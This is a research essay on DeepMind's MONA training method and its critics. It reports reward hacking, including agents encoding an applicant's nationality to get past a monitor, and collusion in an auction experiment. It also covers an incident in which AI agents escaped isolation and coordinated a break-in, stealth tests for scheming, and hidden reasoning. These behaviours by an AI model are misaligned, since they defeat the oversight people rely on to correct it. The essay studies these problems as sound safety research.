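MONA's protection depends on where the approval comes from. The paper ranks six options, roughly from the safest to the least safe.

| Source of the approval | What it can reward |
|---|---|
| The overseer forecasts how they would finish the task themselves | Only steps towards plans the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer forecasts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Also plans the overseer can follow but could not have produced |
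| A stronger predictor makes the forecast, such as a prediction market | Also hacks that the predictor foresees and the overseer does not understand |
| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or for real, and the result counts | Hacks that the agent can steer the overseer into completing |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task for real | Everything that ordinary RL rewards |

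The main experiments used the second option, which the authors expect will often be the right one. In the loan task, they also tested an option near the unsafe end, where a frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary and the reward for that decision became the summary's approval. The agent again learned the hack, passing on nationality in a way that influenced the frozen copy, and changing an applicant's nationality again changed the score.

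More accurate forecasts can therefore make MONA less safe. In the gridworld example, an overseer who perfectly forecast the measured reward would know that a first step towards blocking the camera leads to two boxes in 14 more steps. The total for that step would be $-0.01 + 1.86 = 1.85$, and MONA would teach the agent to block the camera. The approval has to reflect what the overseer thinks is good, based only on connections the overseer understands. Prediction markets have the same problem. Traders who noticed that a summary gave away nationality would correctly predict a high reward, and the overseer would approve the summary without knowing why. In the discussion under the blog post, the authors agreed that if a prediction market is used, one can no longer say that individual people understand the agent's strategy.

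The rule against using outcomes has a practical exception. When asked in the same discussion how MONA would train a computer-using agent, Shah recommended letting the overseer see the immediate result of each action, such as the page that opens after a click. He thought this would be safe and prevent many simple mistakes. If the agent was booking a restaurant and the overseer wrongly approved a click on the menu, the overseer could approve going back at the next step. Shah expected such an agent to be somewhat inefficient but still useful.

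Real overseers are imperfect, and a small follow-up replaced the gridworld's exact approval with learned approval. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, first confirmed the original contrast using DeepMind's released data, without repeating the full training. Ordinary RL hacked in 91.5% of cases and did the task as intended in 7.7%, while MONA hacked in 0.0% and did it as intended in 99.9%. Heath then trained two simple classifiers, one to predict intended behaviour and one to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the reward. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

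That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings with a single seed. An agent that has barely learned to move boxes can't block a camera with them, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath acknowledges this and notes that longer training could lead to either better performance or renewed hacking.

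### How MONA differs from RLHF

For a chatbot, RLHF already looks much like MONA, because training doesn't credit a response for what happens later in the conversation. Lindner and his co-authors agree, and see this as a reason to prefer this kind of RLHF to RL on the outcomes of long tasks. But MONA also allows limited optimization of a reward from the environment, such as the number of tests a program passes. With a horizon of a few steps, the agent can learn by trial and error within those steps, and approval guides it beyond them. MONA with a horizon of one step and only human approval is approximately RLHF, and with a horizon as long as the task it is ordinary RL.

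MONA also differs from process supervision, in which an overseer scores each step of a solution. Process supervision specifies only the source of the rewards, while MONA also restricts which actions they reinforce. The ordinary-RL agents in the coding and loan tasks had step-by-step rewards too, but they hacked the reward because training still passed the final reward back to the first step. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed approval-directed agents in 2014, and Shah credits him as a source of the idea behind MONA. Shah described the paper's aims as making the idea more rigorous, distinguishing it from other kinds of process supervision and showing its benefits in experiments.

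### How far the evidence reaches

The language-model tasks had only two steps, and the longer tasks took place in a toy grid. This is limited evidence for a method meant for very capable systems that make long plans. The authors built all three environments to make hacking easy to produce and measure. When a reader asked for tests on tasks not chosen for this purpose, the authors replied that they had tried more realistic settings, but had found it hard to get even ordinary multi-step RL working on language models. The core team had by then moved on to other projects.

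The coding experiment also had an unusual starting point. Gemini was already so good at simple programming that training could hardly improve it, so the team made room for improvement by telling the model that it was a "bad programmer" and should write an incorrect solution. The authors believe this subtly affected what the model tried during training, so the experiment may not show how often hacking would arise from a normal start.

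The authors report a further, inconclusive experiment in an appendix. Two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, and each was guaranteed to value the item more than the other did in half of them. The authors expected ordinary RL to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to teach them to compete. The agents did compete under MONA. Under ordinary RL they explored several ways of colluding, some of which raised their rewards, but they too settled into competitive bidding. The authors suspect this happened because the training setup was complicated, with two agents learning at once over long episodes. Since ordinary RL never settled on collusion, the experiment could not show whether MONA prevents it.

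## Objections to MONA and Lindner's views on safety strategy

Larger experiments could show how well MONA works on long tasks, but they would not settle the objections to the idea itself, some of which are older than the method.

### Short-sighted training and long-term plans

In 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued against training agents myopically, an approach several of his colleagues favoured. He argued that myopic training does not necessarily produce a myopic agent. If an overseer rewards each action for its expected long-term value, the agent has to work out which actions have such value, and planning is the obvious way to do that. The agent may end up thinking much like one trained with ordinary RL.

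Ngo supported this with some algebra. Let $M(s,a)$ be the overseer's score for action $a$ in state $s$, and let $s'$ be the next state. Now define a reward

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

The subtracted term is the score of the best next action, so $R$ contains only what the present step adds. Ordinary RL on $R$ favours the same actions as myopic training on $M$. In the invented gridworld example, a first step towards the hole scores 0.95 and the best step after it scores 0.96. Without discounting, $R$ is −0.01, the penalty for one step. For a first step towards blocking the camera, $R$ is 0.93 − 0.94, again −0.01. An ordinary RL agent trained on these rewards heads for the hole, as MONA's agent did. Any safety benefit must therefore come from how the overseer arrives at the scores.

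In the discussion that followed, Rohin Shah, later senior author on the MONA paper, accepted the algebra but saw no reason to make the conversion, because approval already shows the agent which action was good and with $R$ the agent would have to work this out again. His main argument was that a small mistake in a reward can make a catastrophic plan score highly, whereas a small mistake in approval rarely does, since someone would have to approve the steps that lead to the catastrophe.

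Ngo doubted that approval would stay so harmless. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and the overseer rates each paragraph by how well the finished book will sell. To rate the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest. If the rest contains persuasive propaganda for AI, predicting it in detail may sway the overseer. An overseer who can't predict the text in detail is safe from the propaganda, but also can't reward plans that depend on details. Ngo's example was building a rocket, which requires the right nuts and bolts months in advance.

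The MONA paper in effect accepts this drawback. It also sets a stricter rule than the one Shah suggested in 2020, which would let an overseer watch a whole attempt before approving its steps. Ngo objected that Shah's rule would reinforce every step of a successful manipulation. The loan experiment supports Ngo's objection, because the hack returned when approval depended on the decisions of a frozen copy of the model.

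Like Ngo, Shah did not expect myopic training to produce myopic thinking. Farquhar and colleagues likewise say that MONA removes an incentive but does not guarantee good behaviour. A model may have acquired a character whose goals lead it to hacks that RL never rewarded. An agent may also take a step that looks good in itself and happens to set up a hack. In their blog post, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah added that an agent could reason about its own situation and pick one action that commits its future selves to its goals, which is the possibility closest to Ngo's worry.

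The experiments provide little evidence on this because the language-model agents had no private space for reasoning, so they could not think a hack through before acting. MONA is a good answer to Ngo's point about what training rewards, but it does not address a capable model that pursues a long-term goal for some other reason.

### Good plans that nobody foresees

Ngo also argued that myopic training makes learning much harder. Ordinary RL can reward an agent for an email after the reply arrives, but a MONA overseer has to judge the email when it is sent. Ngo thought AlphaGo would have taken years or decades longer if people had needed to understand the advantages of its moves before training it to make them. Farquhar and colleagues concede that Move 37 would be difficult, if not impossible, to reach with MONA, because the foresight behind it surprised people.

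AXRP's podcast interview *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (2025) discusses whether MONA can lead to AI that is smarter than people. According to the MONA paper, it can in principle. If the approval for each action equals the return that the best possible policy would collect afterwards, an agent that maximizes immediate reward plus approval acts optimally. But an overseer who could give such approval would already know the value of every situation. The paper's theorem shows only that looking one step ahead does not in itself prevent an agent from becoming smarter than people.

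With more realistic overseers, an agent could still surpass people by working faster and at a larger scale than they can. It could also devise a new strategy and explain it to the overseer. If AlphaGo had been able to explain Move 37 convincingly beforehand, an overseer might have approved it. But the paper warns that letting the agent explain its actions makes single-step hacking more likely, because a persuasive but false explanation can also win approval.

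Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how far the developer can trust the reward. Suppose ordinary RL finds a plan that nobody understands. If the plan is good, it gains 10 units over the best plan people do understand, and if it exploits a flaw in the reward, it loses 100. Using it makes sense only if the probability $p$ that it is good satisfies

$$10p > 100(1-p), \qquad\text{so}\qquad p > \tfrac{100}{110} \approx 0.91$$

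In Go, $p$ is practically 1 for a plan that wins, so MONA would only make the program weaker. But an agent that manages a business may find plans whose $p$ nobody can estimate. The objection is therefore right that MONA reduces performance, and it is decisive wherever the measured outcome is what people want.

### Whether the overseer could choose the actions

If the overseer can judge every action, the agent may seem unnecessary. A reader of the blog post asked how MONA would compare with an AI overseer that picked the actions itself. The trained agent might learn to pick the same actions as the overseer, or to pick actions that look impressive but achieve nothing. Training is worthwhile only if it finds useful actions that the overseer would not have thought of.

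One author replied that the experiments showed this kind of improvement. True performance rose during MONA training in both language-model tasks. If the agent and the overseer start as the same model, the agent's initial score is roughly what the overseer would achieve alone, and the trained agent beat that score. The author admitted that this comparison did not quite work for the coding task, because the team had told the agent, but not the grader, to be a bad programmer. Some of the improvement also came from rewards that did not depend on a model's judgement, such as whether the program passed its tests.

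A more general reply is that people can often recognise a good plan that they could not have devised or carried out. Overseers are also slower than agents, as Shah pointed out in 2020. A panel that spends an hour on each action could help train an agent that later takes thousands of actions a day, but it could not do the agent's job. These are good reasons to expect an advantage from training. The paper does not measure this advantage, because it does not compare MONA's agent with an overseer who chooses the actions and can undo mistakes, as the reader proposed.

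### Whether developers would accept the cost

A developer who uses MONA usually gets a lower measured score. In an online discussion of research directions for Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, a critic doubted that MONA would be a sensible use of a company's effort. If the harm it prevents is invisible, the company sees only the lower score. The critic also thought it unlikely that the systems companies will use to speed up safety research would have invisible long-term hacks, and recommended other precautions, such as using weaker models where possible. The critic would give different advice if MONA's drawbacks were very small and decent evidence showed that it had solved invisible problems with catastrophic consequences.

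One of MONA's authors answered that a company can fail to notice a hack and still measure the benefit of removing it. Suppose ordinary RL teaches a coding model to leave out error checks because programs then run faster. The programs later fail in use, and engineers attribute the failures to the difficulty of anticipating everything. A model trained with MONA doesn't learn to leave out the checks. The company notices that this model's code has fewer bugs, even if it never learns why.

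The critic found this at least plausible, and more likely once companies start to see such failures in their products. The author said another reason to begin early is that a company that first tries MONA when problems appear will do it badly, because it will have no practice in giving useful approval. The critic and the author disagreed about whether companies could disclose enough about their training for outsiders to spot the cause of a failure. The author thought this would require drastically more openness, which would conflict with security and commercial interests.

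The error-checking example is hypothetical. The closest evidence is the coding experiment, where a company with the team's held-out tests would have had a commercial reason to choose MONA. A similar result from a real product would be far more persuasive to developers.

### The authors' advice and the events of 2026

In 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised developers not to train their current systems with MONA, because they considered those systems too weak, and their uses too low-stakes, to justify its drawbacks. They recommended first monitoring more closely for reward hacking. Monitoring becomes less reliable once the monitor's output feeds into the reward, because ordinary RL can then teach an agent to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. They compared this to a weak antibiotic, which selects for resistant bacteria.

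Lindner and his co-authors expected MONA to become necessary, though not sufficient, when important reward hacks go undetected or developers can no longer correct them, especially if models can copy themselves. They would use it sooner for a safety property where even rare, disguised failures are unacceptable.

They also advised making each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately, as long as it is safely smaller than anything in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. A turn of dialogue or a single web request is a natural choice today. For a system far more capable than people, a safe step might be very short, but nobody knows how short. Because an agent can still cheat within a step, they recommended combining MONA with scalable oversight.

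The advice rested on the premise that current systems could do only limited harm. That is harder to defend after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, investigated with a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an attack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on a message board nobody had authorised. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn the test's scoring rules. According to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026), about 700 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate worked together on goals that none could have achieved alone.

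A break-in at another company is a serious mistake, but investigators could reconstruct what the agents did, so it was not the kind of undetectable hack that MONA is meant to prevent. The authors' advice to monitor first has therefore held up better than their belief that little was at stake.

MONA is a training method, so it could not have stopped this attack while OpenAI was testing the agents, but it might have made such behaviour less likely. Learning the scoring rules raises an agent's score only if the agent later uses them, so the two steps together fit the definition of a multi-step hack. If OpenAI had trained these agents with ordinary RL on the results of long tasks, the training would have rewarded any similar steps that raised a score. MONA would have rewarded those steps only if an overseer had approved of them beforehand, and an overseer would presumably reject the use of an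 unauthorised message board.

This might not have been enough. In a hacking test, breaking into a computer can look like the assigned work, and an overseer who judges one action at a time may not notice that the target is a real company. The agents may also have cared about their scores for reasons that no particular reward explains, which is Ngo's objection again. The incident also involved hundreds of agents, and the paper's only multi-agent experiment, the auction, was inconclusive.

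### From reward hacking to scheming

Lindner's recent work is mainly about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. In April 2025 he posted an update, written in the team's name, on how MONA relates to scheming. Many safety researchers expect scheming to arise when a model learns the wrong goal in training, even if the rewards were correct. MONA does not address this problem directly. The team argues that work on reward hacking is still useful because developers may want AI systems to do alignment research, where good work is hard to specify. A system that had learned to produce convincing but flawed research could mislead the people who rely on it to make later systems safe.

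The update also suggests that MONA could help against scheming indirectly. Overseers can supervise a model more easily if its written reasoning is readable, but ordinary RL can teach a model to encode information in its text, as it did in the loan task. MONA removes the reward for encoding information to use in a later step. A model that already had a hidden goal could still have other motives to hide its reasoning.

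On his page at MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, Lindner lists two interests that follow from this gap. He wants to test whether models can reason deceptively and to find out how useful their written reasoning is to overseers. Both lines of research could help even if a model's hidden goal did not come from reward hacking.

The case for testing abilities is that a model can't scheme successfully without certain skills. Lindner and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a set of such tests in May 2025. Five tested stealth, a model's ability to reason about oversight and get around it, and eleven tested situational awareness, its ability to reason about itself and its surroundings and use this to reach a goal. They argued that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly unable to cause severe harm by scheming in real use. None of the leading models they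 tested showed a worrying level of either ability.

That result applies to models from early 2025, and an argument from inability has to be made again for each new model. The Hugging Face attack showed that agents in 2026 could get around the isolation meant to separate them and work together for days, though it does not prove that they were scheming, since they may only have been pursuing better scores. Developers can no longer assume that leading models lack such abilities, and have to rely more on finding out what a model is trying to do.

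### Written reasoning without pressure to hide

Reading a model's reasoning is one way to find out. Researchers already knew that training against a monitor can teach a model to hide what the monitor penalizes, and many concluded that developers should avoid such training. An accident in the loan task suggests that avoiding it may not be enough.

In one run, the team accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's penalty, so mentioning the applicant's nationality in the summary earned extra reward. The ordinary-RL agent still left nationality out and conveyed it indirectly, although it could have stated it openly, earned the extra reward and used the information to make its decision. The results were almost the same as with the penalty.

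According to the update, safety training before the experiment had made the model reluctant to show bias in a loan decision. RL reinforces only what a model tries. If a model names the nationality in one summary out of 100,000 on average, a run of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of never producing the rewarded behaviour. The model's starting habits mattered in the coding task too. In early versions, the model was so unlikely to cheat that ordinary RL and MONA both produced honest agents.

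Lindner's team drew a wider conclusion about models trained not to reason openly about deception. If a developer later trains such a model on tasks that reward deception, it might learn to deceive without ever writing down a deceptive thought, even though nobody trained it against a monitor of its reasoning.

The evidence for this is suggestive. The reversed reward was an accident in a two-step task, and the team did not test its explanation by repeating the run with a model that had no safety training. The update cites Arditi and colleagues, who used a variant of the loan task without a monitor and also found encoded reasoning when they rewarded the use of nationality. Neither result shows that a model could hide a long and complicated plan this way. A model may need to write down its reasoning for difficult tasks, whether or not it usually does so.

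Incomplete written reasoning can still be useful, and METR's investigators examined the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. But if Lindner's team is right, a developer can't treat innocent-looking reasoning as proof of innocent intentions just because no monitor affected the reward. The team proposed measuring how inclined a model is to do particular kinds of reasoning openly, then testing how this inclination affects what a monitor catches.
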